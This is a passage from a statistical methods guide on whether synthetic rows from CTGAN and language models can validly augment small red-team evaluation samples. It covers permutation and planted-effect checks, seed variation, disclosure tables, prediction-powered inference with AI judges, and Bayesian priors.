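*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested twelve more elaborate measures of realism and diversity on artificial data with known faults, and every one failed many of the checks.

### Agreement with 60 sessions

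All these scores compare synthetic rows with the sample, but the team wants to know about the population. Diefenbacher and colleagues give a formula for the KS distance to expect between two samples from the same distribution:

expected distance ≈ 0.87 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 60 real sessions and a very large synthetic sample, this difference is about 0.11 (slightly less for a column with many repeated values, such as the number of turns). A generator that had learned the true population would therefore differ from the real sessions by about 0.11, while one that only copied those sessions would differ by 0.

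A small sample also makes a check easy to pass. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) sets a KS limit proportional to √(2/n), so the limit widens as n shrinks. For 60 sessions at the usual 5% level, it is about 0.25. If half the real sessions had fewer than six turns, a synthetic table where 74% did could still pass. Classifier tests are also imprecise. With 60 real and 60 synthetic rows, chance moves the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, so a result of 0.60 would be hard to interpret. Räisä and colleagues require a measure to give stable results only from about 1,000 real records upwards.

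### Step 1: shuffle the system labels

If the team randomly reassigns the labels "System A" and "System B" among the 120 real sessions, any difference between the groups is due to chance. A sound procedure should then report a difference in at most 5% of shuffles. The team can measure the actual rate by repeating everything it did with the real table:

```
false_positives = 0
failed_runs = 0

repeat 1,500 times:
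    table = copy of the 120 real sessions
    shuffle the "system" column   (still 60 A and 60 B)
    train a new CTGAN on table, including any tuning
    generate 600 rows for each system
    p = p-value from the planned analysis
    if training or analysis failed: failed_runs += 1
    else if p < 0.05: false_positives += 1

pass if failed_runs = 0 and false_positives <= 89
```

More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the false positive rate. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/R) for a rate p and R repetitions. With 1,500 repetitions, the number used in *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, the standard error at a rate of 5% is about 0.6 percentage points. A procedure with a true rate of 5% would then produce 75 false positives on average, with a less than 5% chance of producing more than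 89. If the true rate were 7%, that chance would be about 94%.

It makes sense to start with 100 shuffles and stop if 10 or more give a false positive. The naive analysis would fail this check, because about 55% of shuffles would give a false positive even with an ideal generator. Fisher's exact test on the shuffled real sessions would never give one, because five failures are too few to reach significance however they are split.

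The loop has to include every choice the team made. If the team trained three generators and kept the one with the best fidelity scores, it must do the same in each repetition. It also has to investigate failed runs instead of dropping them, since training may fail more often on unusual tables. Some software resets its random seed internally, which would make the repetitions nearly identical, so the team should check that two runs on the same table give different rows.

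The same shuffles can replace an invalid p-value with a valid one. The team runs the procedure once with the real labels and counts how many of the w shuffles produce a difference at least as large. If the count is b, the p-value is

(b + 1) / (w + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states when this formula is exact. Many programs use b/w instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that such p-values are usually too small by about 1/w. For the two-system table, a very large synthetic sample that copied the failure rates exactly would have a shuffled p-value of about 0.36, the same as Fisher's test gives on the real sessions.

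Shuffling works only if the labels are interchangeable when the systems are equally safe. If testers used more role-play attacks on System A, the team should shuffle labels only within each attack type. It should also keep repetitions of the same script together. With five failures, the check covers only a few splits. A generator that always erased the difference between systems could also pass it easily.

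### Step 2: plant a known effect

To test whether the procedure can recover a real difference, the team can simulate sessions from rules it wrote itself. It might set the overall failure rate at 20% for System A and 5% for System B, with higher rates in long conversations than in short ones. In each repetition, it simulates 60 sessions per system, trains a new CTGAN, generates the synthetic rows and records the estimated difference with its 95% interval. It should also repeat the simulation with a smaller difference and with no difference.

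With 1,500 repetitions, the procedure passes if at least 1,411 of the intervals contain the true difference. The average estimate should also be close to 15 points. Chance would typically move that average by only about 0.15 points, so an average of 10 would mean that the generator was making the systems look more alike than they are.

Resampling the real table can't replace writing the rules. The real table has a 5-point difference, so every resampled table would come from a population with that difference, even if the two systems are equally safe.

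In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-effect test on four generators designed for survival data. They simulated clinical trials with 300 treated patients and 300 controls, then replaced the controls with 300 synthetic ones, repeating each setting 100 times. All four generators produced too many false positives, even those with good fidelity scores.

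The researchers then generated 200 synthetic control groups for each trial and kept the one whose survival pattern best matched the real training controls. In the simpler of their two settings, tests using controls from their own generator now detected real effects about as often as tests using 300 real controls would, even though the generator had trained on only 100. They describe this as a genuine augmentation effect. But false positives remained too common, and became more common as the researchers multiplied the size of the control group by a larger factor.

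A simple calculation predicts this pattern. If the selected group matched its 100 training patients exactly, a test that counted it as 300 patients would give false positives about 17% of the time. A test that finds differences too easily will also detect more real ones, so the higher detection rate isn't good evidence that the synthetic patients added anything.

The planted-effect test is only as realistic as the team's rules, and 60 sessions per system are too few to show which rules are right. The team should therefore try several versions, including one where nearly all of a system's failures come from a single combination of attack type and length.

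### Step 3: generate more rows

The team generates 60, 600 and 6,000 rows per system from the same trained generator and repeats the analysis each time. This takes minutes and requires no retraining. The results below assume that the generator copies the real failure rates exactly.

| Synthetic sessions per system | Difference | Naive standard error | Naive p-value | Corrected standard error | Corrected p-value |
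|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.0 points | 3.6 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 5.0 points | 1.2 | 0.00002 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 6,000 | 5.0 points | 0.4 | practically 0 | 3.7 | 0.17 |

The analysis fails if the p-value keeps falling as synthetic rows are added while the difference stays the same. It passes if the standard error levels off at or above the 3.6 points from the real sessions. If the conclusion changes between 600 and 6,000 rows, it depends on a row count the team chose for convenience.

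A small n doesn't weaken this check, but passing it shows very little because the corrected formula levels off with any generator. That includes the CTGANs whose corrected intervals usually missed the true mean age in the census experiment.

### Step 4: change the seed and the sample

The team next retrains CTGAN about 50 times on the same 120 sessions, changing only the random seed, and generates a very large sample each time. The standard deviation of the 50 estimated differences measures only the noise from training. To include uncertainty from the real sample, the team then trains 200 more generators, each on 60 sessions drawn with replacement from System A's records and 60 from System B's.

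The procedure passes if its reported standard error is at least as large as the spread across the 200 resamples. The conclusion should also hold for nearly all of the 50 seeds. If System A looks worse with 30 seeds and System B looks worse with the other 20, the team shouldn't report the result from any single seed.

The apparent gain from synthetic data can depend heavily on the generator's random seed. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) trained four generators on the same short molecular simulation, changing only the seed. Depending on the seed, their output was as accurate as 2.5 to 5 times the amount of training data.

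Readers also need to know which random step the seeds control. *XGenBoost* (2026) reports results over 20 sampling seeds. On one small dataset, CTGAN had an average column score of 0.714 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The paper gives a single training time for each generator, so the seeds probably produced 20 samples from one trained network. If so, the standard deviation does not show how much the score would change after retraining.

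At n = 60, many resamples will omit System B's only failure. If System B had no failures, no resample would contain one, and the spread could falsely suggest that its failure rate was known exactly. The exact interval from the real sessions is safer in that case. Retraining also can't reveal regularisation bias.

### Step 5: compare with simpler methods

The synthetic rows should have to outperform methods that use only the real sessions. In a plain bootstrap, the team draws 60 sessions with replacement from each system's records, calculates the difference in failure rates and repeats this several thousand times. For the two-system table, the middle 95% of these differences runs from about −1.7 to 11.7 percentage points.

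The team should also fit a penalised logistic regression to the 120 real sessions, with the system, attack type and number of turns as predictors. Five failures are too few for ordinary logistic regression, which can give infinite estimates when a category contains no failures. The penalty avoids this by pulling extreme estimates towards zero.

The team should compare the methods on the simulated data from step 2, where it knows the true difference. CTGAN passes if its intervals are narrower than those from the other methods and still contain the true difference about 95% of the time. The bootstrap and the regression are also unreliable with so few failures, so the team should check their coverage in the same simulations.

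### Step 6: hold back real sessions

If there are enough real sessions, the team should set some aside before any tuning or training, so that it can compare the synthetic rows with sessions the generator has never seen. The generator passes if its rows are about as close to the held-back sessions as the real training sessions are, and if a model trained on its rows predicts the held-back failures about as well as one trained on the real training sessions.

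Checking against held-back sessions isn't practical for the two-system table. If the team held back 30 of the 120 sessions, there is a 23% chance that none would be a failure, and any failures among them would leave the generator fewer to learn from. Measuring a 4% failure rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 380 held-back sessions, and a team that has collected that many may have little reason to generate more.

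### What to disclose

To judge a result from synthetic rows, readers need to see the result from the real data and the choices behind the synthetic one. A disclosure for the two-system table might look like this.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Real sessions (n) | 60 per system, and whether any repeat the same script |
| Real failures | 4 for System A, 1 for System B |
| Synthetic sessions (m) | 600 per system, and why the team chose that number |
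| Real-only result | 5.0 points, 95% interval −2.1 to 12.1, Fisher p-value 0.36 |
| Result from synthetic rows | 5.0 points, corrected interval −2.5 to 12.5 |
| Generator | software version, settings, tuning, and every generator the team tried |
| Seeds | how many training runs, the spread of their results, and any failed runs |
| Checks | false positives out of 1,500 shuffles, and coverage in the planted-effect test |
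| Plan | the date the team fixed it, and any later changes |

Before training on the real labels, the team should fix a plan that names the estimand, the generator, m, the seeds, the statistical test and the pass conditions for each check. Someone who can choose the seed or the number of rows after seeing the p-value can often get the answer they want. Wherever the team states its conclusion, including in the summary, it should report the real-only result next to the result from synthetic rows.

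## Uses in prediction, study planning and data sharing

Synthetic rows can be useful even when nobody counts them as evidence. A team might use them to train a model that predicts which sessions contain failures, to rehearse an analysis before running any tests, or to share with outsiders in place of confidential records.

### Extra rows as regularisation

A flexible model trained on 50 sessions tends to overfit, learning patterns that arose by chance in the sample. If tester 07 ran two sessions of more than ten turns and both happened to fail, a model built from decision trees might predict failure for every such session. A generator will usually produce some similar sessions that passed, and adding them to the training data weakens that rule. The model then relies more on broad patterns, which are more likely to hold for new sessions. Methods that discourage overfitting are called regularisation.

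The added rows change how the software uses the real sessions, much as a limit on tree size would, but they provide no new evidence about the AI systems. A developer can check whether the change helped by testing on held-out real cases. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers often have a few hundred real cases, enough to test a model but too few to train it well. They also cite studies in which generators trained on the developer's own data did about as well as, or only modestly better than, simple oversampling or SMOTE.

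### When extra rows improved predictions

A research group in Ottawa has run the largest tests on health data. In *Augmenting small tabular health data*, Liu and colleagues (2025) set aside 30% of each of 13 large datasets for testing and drew training samples of 20 to 50,000 records from the rest. They trained CTGAN and three other generators on each sample, added varying numbers of synthetic rows, and trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on the combined table.

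The extra rows often helped when the real sample was small or medium-sized, sometimes raising the AUROC by more than 0.1. With large samples, they did little or made predictions worse. The noticeable gains ended at about 650 real records on a simple table of hospital claims, but continued to about 3,000 on a table of drug side effects, whose categorical columns had many more categories. No generator was best in every case.

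Datasets were also more likely to benefit if the original model predicted poorly. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because a model that did badly in an unlucky training run would probably do better after retraining, with or without synthetic rows.

Liu and colleagues then tried the method on seven small datasets, and the AUROC rose in all of them, by 16% on average. This figure is probably too high. For each dataset, they tried four generators and up to a million added rows, then reported the best score on the same test cases they had used to choose it. The best of so many attempts would usually beat the original model even if the synthetic rows did nothing. The largest gain, from 0.51 to 0.73, came from the smallest dataset, with 92 records, where chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.06.

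They attribute the gains to greater diversity in the data rather than to the larger number of rows. To test this, they added copies of real rows instead of synthetic ones, and the copies did worse on six of the seven datasets. But the comparison favoured the generator, because they used the number of rows that had worked best for it. On two datasets, their measure of added diversity was zero to four decimal places, yet the AUROC rose by 8.5% and 20%.

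### A better predictor needed less help

*An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, avoids the selection problem. It uses 10,000 real records to choose the number of synthetic rows and another 10,000 to measure the result. The researchers drew 50 and 350 records from each of the 13 large datasets and compared LightGBM with TabPFN, a model already trained on a large collection of artificial prediction tasks.

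| Average change in AUROC from adding rows | 50 real records | 350 real records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | +0.076 | +0.008 |
| TabPFN | +0.009 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) |

The LightGBM gains in the table came from generators based on pretrained language models. These beat the best of CTGAN and the other ordinary generators by 0.021 AUROC at 50 records and 0.011 at 350. Subtracting these margins from the gains suggests that the best ordinary generator raised AUROC by about 0.055 at 50 records and didn't improve it at 350.

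The published differences also imply that, at 50 records, TabPFN without added rows beat LightGBM with them by about 0.02. TabPFN's earlier training had presumably already given it sensible assumptions about small tables. Adding rows made TabPFN's predicted probabilities somewhat more accurate at 50 records, but copies of real rows worked about as well as synthetic ones. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the larger sample size drives the benefit. Copying rows adds no new patients, so any benefit from copying must come from how the model responds to a longer table.

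### Ranking sessions for human review

A safety team could use such a model to decide which sessions people should read first. Suppose the team has 5,000 recorded sessions, 100 of which contain undiscovered failures, and its staff can read 250. Reading at random would find about 5 failures. If the model's scores for failures and passes follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.70 would put about 18 failures in the top 250, and one with 0.75 would put about 23. Synthetic rows would be worth using if they raised the AUROC by that much.

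The team has to measure the improvement on real, human-labelled sessions, including a random sample of those the model ranked low. Otherwise the team would never learn about the failures the model missed. Sessions that use the same attack script should all go into the same set, either training or test, and the generator must be trained only on the training set. Otherwise its rows can pass information about the test sessions to the model and inflate the score.

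The two-system table is too small for this test. With 5 failures and 115 passes, the AUROC of a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 0.13, so the team couldn't reliably detect a gain of 0.076. The team also shouldn't estimate the overall failure rate from the top-ranked sessions, just as it shouldn't from targeted follow-up tests.

### Trials that recruited too few patients

A team that planned 100 sessions per system but completed only 60 might want to generate the other 40. In the closest published case, *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) took nine completed breast cancer trials and removed the last 10% to 50% of patients from each. They then trained generators on the remaining patients, replaced the removed patients with synthetic ones, and repeated the published analysis.

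The best method, which generates one column at a time with decision trees, reproduced 88% to 100% of the published conclusions with up to 40% of patients removed. El Kababji and colleagues suggest that generators could compensate for the missing patients in trials that recruit as few as 60% of their planned number.

El Kababji and colleagues validated the augmented results against the full results of the same trials, so at least half of the patients were the same in both. The remaining real patients therefore also need to be analysed alone, for comparison. El Kababji and colleagues report that analysis for two levels of patient removal, and the appendix, *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, gives the results for each generator. The counts below cover the eight comparisons that every method could complete.

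| Data analysed | Conclusions reproduced, 20% removed | Conclusions reproduced, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining real patients only | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| With copies of real patients | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| With decision-tree patients | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| With CTGAN patients | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The synthetic patients made almost no difference. Seven of the eight original conclusions were of no significant difference, which a smaller trial will usually find too. The one significant result was from a trial of a nausea drug. CTGAN reproduced that result with 20% and 30% of patients removed, but not with 10%, 40% or 50%. The decision-tree method reproduced it with up to 40% removed.

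The standard errors were probably too small, so a result that stayed significant isn't necessarily a success. El Kababji and colleagues used Reiter's rule, v̄ + b/K, with ten synthetic versions of each trial. That rule is meant for tables in which the generator replaces observed values, but here the generator had no data from the missing patients. With 40% of patients missing and an ideal generator, the true variance is about 1.7 times that of a full trial, but the rule gives only about 1.04 times. A test based on the rule would give a false positive about 13% of the time.

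The study also assumes that early and late patients respond to treatment in the same way. El Kababji and colleagues found no significant trend in the trials they could check, but they warn that surgical trials might have one because surgeons improve with practice. Red-team testers also improve, and if they find their best attacks in the last 40 sessions, a generator trained on the first 60 will underestimate the failure rate. The study also left out side effects, partly because there are too few to train a generator well. Failures in a red-team table are similarly scarce.

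### Rehearsing a study

Before running expensive tests, a team can try out its analysis code on a synthetic table. This may reveal that the code crashes when one system has no failures, or that it reads "pass" as "failure". Even a crude generator is good enough for this. But to compare estimators, the team must know the right answer, so it has to plant a known effect in the data, as in the earlier check.

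The team can also estimate how many real sessions it needs. Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* for a trial in which patients who don't respond to one treatment are randomly assigned again. Their pilot had only 48 cancer patients, so they added background data from an earlier trial with 245. They generated synthetic patients in the order of the trial, with background first, then treatment, follow-up and outcome. For each planned trial size from 100 to 3,000, they simulated the trial many times and counted how often the test detected the effect.

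They chose the effect size instead of using the pilot's estimate. A generator trained on the two-system table would build in that table's 5-point difference, which is very uncertain. The failure rates below are all compatible with the 120 sessions, but they require studies of very different sizes. The session counts come from the usual approximation, which is rough for rare failures.

| True failure rates | Sessions per system for an 80% chance of detection |
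|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | about 100 |
| 6.7% and 1.7% | about 250 |
| 5% and 2.5% | about 900 |
| 4.5% and 3.5% | about 6,000 |

If the team planned 250 sessions per system and the true rates were 5% and 2.5%, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The team should plan enough sessions to detect the smallest difference that would affect a decision. A formula is enough to plan a comparison of two failure rates, but a generator can help when the design has several stages or some sessions end early.

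Even with a chosen effect, other assumptions can change the number of patients a study needs. Petrakos and colleagues compared three definitions of a patient who responds to treatment, and the strictest one required the fewest patients. They obtained the chosen effect by adjusting the benefit of one second-stage treatment, which only non-responders could receive. A stricter definition put more patients on that treatment and so increased the overall effect. Adjusting a different treatment might have changed the ranking.

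### Sharing sensitive records

Red-team records can contain working attacks, the names of vulnerable companies and the identities of testers. A synthetic table might let outsiders study the results without seeing the records. *Can synthetic data accurately mimic oncology clinical trials?* describes synthetic versions of five cancer trials that led to the same conclusions as the original studies. It also reports how well an attacker could tell whether a particular person was in the real data. The attacker's score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the guesses, was below the accepted limit of 0.2 in every trial.

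A record can be badly exposed even when the overall score is low. For example, CTGAN may closely copy System B's only failure. Tuning can increase the copying. When Huet-Dastarac and colleagues tuned generators on very small samples, the synthetic data became more like resampled real rows. CTGAN also reproduces category names exactly, so if a column names the company that testers attacked, that name will appear in the synthetic table. The team has to remove or recode such columns before training.

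Data sharing also faces a general trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues explain that anyone who gets accurate answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most of its records, whether the answers come from a synthetic table or another source. They therefore recommend sharing synthetic data only when the owner knows in advance which few analyses it must support. The US Census Bureau took this approach in 2020, preserving selected population statistics and adding noise to protect individuals.

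The Bureau used differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that the published data would look almost the same with or without any one record. This works better for a census than for a table with five failures. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise added to each failure count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 2. System A had three more failures than System B, and noise of that size could hide or reverse the difference.

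If outsiders only need the failure rates, the team can publish the four counts of passes and failures. For more complicated questions, outsiders can write and test code on a synthetic table, then send the code to the team to run on the real sessions. The team would still need to check that the results don't reveal individual records.

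## Ways to bring in information the sample does not contain

A team can estimate a failure rate more precisely by adding new observations or by making an assumption. Both are legitimate if readers can see how much each contributed. For example, the team can state the assumption that System A resembles the ten systems it tested earlier, and a critic can look for reasons to doubt it. The assumptions in a CTGAN are much harder to state or challenge.

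### Many real sessions, few human verdicts

Some sessions are cheap to run but expensive to judge. An automated attacker might complete 6,000 sessions overnight, when experts have time to read only 60 of the transcripts. An AI judge can score all of them, though it will make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed using the few expert verdicts to correct the many machine verdicts. For a failure rate, the corrected estimate from prediction-powered inference (PPI) is

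estimate = machine's rate in the N sessions − (machine's rate − human rate in the n sessions)

If f is the machine's verdict on a session and Y is the human's, each scored as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the variance is

σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n

The second term depends on how often the machine and the human disagree, not on how often the system fails. If they rarely disagree, 60 human verdicts are enough for a fairly precise correction.

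Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, and the machine and the human disagree on 1% of sessions, equally often in each direction. The 60 human verdicts alone give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. With 6,000 machine verdicts, it falls to

√(0.0475/6,000 + 0.01/60) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

Getting the same precision from human verdicts alone would take about 270 sessions. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 60 comparisons, so scoring another 54,000 sessions by machine would hardly help. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

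The correction can also reverse a comparison. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a comparison between two versions of an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The new version was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it wrote shorter feedback and the AI judge favoured long answers. The judge had passed an ordinary agreement check with a score of 0.83, yet its scores put the new version 0.08 points behind. After a correction based on 15 human-scored items per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

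Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts per system and sets a minimum of 15. The team must choose the sessions for human review at random and must not use them to improve the judge's instructions. It can send more of the doubtful sessions to people, as Stanford AIMS Lab suggests, but must then weight each verdict by the inverse of that session's chance of selection.

### When the check finds no disagreement

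If the true disagreement rate is 1%, the 60 double-judged sessions have a 55% chance of containing no disagreements. The usual formula then treats the judge as perfect and gives a standard error of about 0.3 points. If all the judge's errors are missed failures, the measured failure rate is 4% instead of the true 5%, and the 95% interval, about 3.5% to 4.5%, excludes the true rate. This would happen in more than half of all studies.

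As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary sessions to the human-judged set, one where the judge raises a false alarm and one where it misses a failure. This raises the standard error to about 2.3 points, which removes most of the apparent gain over the 60 human verdicts. The larger error is reasonable, because 60 agreements in a row are compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 5%.

Real judges may also disagree with people much more often than 1% of the time. The automated evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples and missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. In the example above, a judge that missed a third of failures and wrongly flagged 3% of safe sessions would give a standard error of about 2.75 points, almost the same as with no judge.

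A refined version, PPI++, reduces the weight of the machine verdicts when they correlate weakly with the human ones. Its developers showed that with enough human verdicts, it is at least as precise as using those verdicts alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee can fail in small samples, because the team must estimate the weight from the same few verdicts. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between machine and human verdicts exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.13 for 60 sessions. Most usable judges should exceed that threshold. More seriously, the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same verdicts set the weight and measure the error.

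Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the related question of whether a failure rate is below a safety limit. They use human verdicts to estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, then make the limit stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. But a team can estimate the share of failures the judge catches only from failures that people have confirmed, and 60 sessions at a 5% failure rate would contain about three. Their main example is easier, with a limit of 25% and 100 human verdicts.

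### Why CTGAN rows cannot replace the unjudged sessions

PPI needs thousands of real sessions, and rearranging its formula shows why:

estimate = human rate in the n sessions + (machine's rate in the N sessions − machine's rate in the n sessions)

The term in brackets supplies the new information. If the machine finds a higher failure rate in the 6,000 sessions than in the 60, the 60 probably had unusually few failures, and the estimate goes up. Synthetic rows have no transcripts for a judge to read. The team could predict each outcome from the other columns, but a perfect copy of the 60 sessions would give the same machine rate as the originals. The term in brackets would then be zero, and the estimate would equal the human rate. If the copy were imperfect, the generator's errors would enter the estimate through that term.

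PPI therefore reduces the work of judging sessions but not the work of running them. It would suit a company with millions of recorded conversations. If each session takes an expert tester an hour, there would not be 6,000 transcripts to score. Automated attacks could supply them, but the result would then describe how the system fails under automated attacks.

### Priors with a declared weight

A Bayesian prior brings in an assumption explicitly. For a failure rate, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which acts like a batch of extra passes and failures added to the real ones. Readers can see how much the assumption counts from the size of the batch.

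In partial pooling, the batch can come from other AI systems. Suppose the team has run the same test on many earlier systems, whose true failure rates averaged 4% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is equivalent to 3.8 failures in 95 sessions. System A's estimate becomes (4 + 3.8) / (60 + 95), or 5.0%, and System B's becomes 3.1%. The added information comes from real sessions on other systems and the assumption that A and B are comparable to them. That assumption may be wrong if System B uses a new kind of safeguard. The team also can't estimate the spread between systems from A and B alone.

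A power prior uses data from one closely related study, usually with less weight than the new data. The team raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, so at 0.2 each old session counts as a fifth of a new one. Suppose an earlier version of System B failed in 12 of 200 sessions. The estimate for the current version is 1.7% if the team ignores the old sessions, 3.4% if it uses a power of 0.2, and 5.0% if it counts them fully. The data provide little basis for choosing among these powers, so the team should fix the power in advance and report the other results too.

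*Catalytic Priors* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a third method, in which synthetic rows are appropriate. The analyst fits a simple model to the real data, generates M synthetic rows from it, and gives them the combined weight of τ real rows, so each counts as τ/M of a real row. The analyst then fits a more complicated model to the real and synthetic rows together. Generating more synthetic rows doesn't strengthen the prior, because τ stays the same.

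For the two-system table, the simple model might predict that both systems fail in 4.2% of sessions. If the team generates 400 rows for each system and gives each row a weight of 0.1, the rows count as 40 sessions per system. The table compares this with partial pooling and with counting the same synthetic rows in full.

| Analysis | System A | System B | Difference in points (approximate 95% interval) |
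|---|---|---|---|
| Real sessions only | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5.0 (−2.1 to 12.1) |
| Partial pooling with earlier systems | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.9 (−2.4 to 6.3) |
| Catalytic prior, weight 0.1 per row | 5.7% | 2.7% | 3.0 (−2.5 to 8.5) |
| Same synthetic rows, weight 1 per row | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 (−1.9 to 3.2) |

The catalytic interval is narrower than the interval from the real rows alone only because the team assumed that the systems are similar. The synthetic rows came from the same 120 sessions, so they add no other information about A or B. A reader who rejects the assumption can remove it by setting the weight of the synthetic rows to zero.

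A weight of 40 is also heavy. *Catalytic Priors* gives a simple default, which is a total weight equal to the number of unknown quantities in the complicated model. A logistic regression with an intercept, one term for the system, two for the attack type and one for the number of turns has five unknown quantities. The 800 synthetic rows for the two systems would then count as five sessions in total, with about 0.2 failures among them. That weight prevents infinite estimates when one attack type has no failures, but it is too small to determine the conclusion. A CTGAN would be a strange choice for the simple model, since it has more than 100,000 adjustable parameters and the regression has five.

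### Generators that learned from other data

Language models and tabular foundation models were trained on other data, so they may contain relevant information that the 120 sessions don't, such as which attacks tend to work on systems like System B.

Some evidence suggests that this knowledge helps with small tables. *MALLM-GAN* (Ling, Jiang and Kim, 2024) used GPT-4o to generate rows from tables of 25 to 200 records. The prompt described how researchers had collected the data and which columns probably influence which. The method then used a classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, and a second copy of GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to make that harder. Predictive models generally did better with these rows than with CTGAN's, including on two private medical datasets that were presumably not in GPT-4o's training data. The advantage faded with 400 to 800 records. The experiments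 measured prediction, so they don't show whether a confidence interval based on the rows would contain the true value.

Outside knowledge can also override the data. The two language models that produced no frauds for Pelusi and colleagues also got the frequencies of many other categories wrong. For the month-of-contact column in a bank's marketing data, the total variation distance was 0.38 for one model and 0.58 for the other, even with 100 examples in the prompt. Copying the frequencies in 100 random records would have given an error of about 0.12 to 0.14 on columns of this kind. Stating the frequency in the prompt did not solve the problem in the fraud test, where every prompt gave the fraud rate and the two models still produced no frauds. Both models had seven billion parameters, and much larger models may follow the examples better.

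A safety team could run into the same problem if it uses a language model trained on many reports of role-play attacks. The model might generate role-play failures for System B even when the real sessions show that System B resists them. Stanford AIMS Lab also warns of evaluation circularity, in which a test may miss a model family's blind spots because the same family writes and takes it.

This matters less when a language model writes new attacks and the team runs them on System B. Each session is then a new observation, because its outcome is real even though the prompt is synthetic. The team still has to check that the attacks resemble the ones it cares about. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests comparing the difficulty of the synthetic attacks with the difficulty of 20 to 50 human-written ones, and trusting the synthetic attacks only if the correlation is above 0.8.

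### How many real cases a simulated one is worth

Survey researchers have made the most progress in measuring how useful a pretrained model's outside knowledge is. They ask language models to answer questions as members of the public would, then compare the results with real people's answers.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn that comparison into a sample size. Suppose 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but the language model says yes 60% of the time. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. In their illustration, it no longer does so beyond about 18 answers. To find a safe number for a new question, they use old questions with known human answers:

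1. For each old question, compute a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers.
2. Count how often the interval misses the average human answer.
3. Choose the largest k for which the miss rate has stayed below a set limit at every size up to k.

For yes-or-no questions, the chosen k is roughly the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. It varied considerably between models and subjects. If a safety team chose k the same way, using attack types whose failure rates it already knew, and k was 20, it should treat 10,000 simulated sessions as about 20 real ones.

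*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to studies that also have some real answers. It uses past tasks to find how many simulated answers can be added, and at what weight, while keeping the intervals valid. In its survey experiments, the intervals became substantially narrower and still had the intended coverage. The total weight determines how much of the simulator's error enters the estimate. If 60 real sessions are combined with simulated sessions that have a total weight of 20, the simulated ones make up a quarter of the estimate, so a 4-point error in the simulator shifts the estimate by 1 point.

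The guarantee holds on average over many tasks, so the method may still fail badly on a particular one. If a team had only 20 earlier red-team studies and wanted 95% coverage, it could allow only one miss.

Results for one model may not apply to another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends checking each combination of model, prompt and settings separately. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares language models with a simple baseline that predicts answers from demographic data, and a safety team could use a regression on its real sessions as a similar baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated answers exaggerate effects, so researchers who use them as pilot data to plan a study recruit too few real people.

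### Getting more from each real session

A team can often learn more by changing what it records or which attacks it runs. Recording only pass or fail hides the difference between a firm refusal and a reply that nearly gave the attacker what they wanted. Suppose the team instead scores how harmful each reply is and counts any score above a fixed threshold as a failure. If both systems' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, failure rates of 6.7% and 1.7% mean that their average scores differ by 0.63 standard deviations. The team would then need about 40 sessions per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with at least 250 if it recorded only passes and failures.

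This gain depends on the shape of the curves. One system could give milder replies than another on average and still produce more extreme ones, so comparing average scores would make the more dangerous system look safer. The team should check that the highest scores fit the assumed curve, though 60 sessions will contain only a few such scores.

Adaptive testing changes the choice of attacks. If System B resists an attack, the tester tries a harder one, and if it fails, an easier one. In the model that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, the chance of resisting is

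1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

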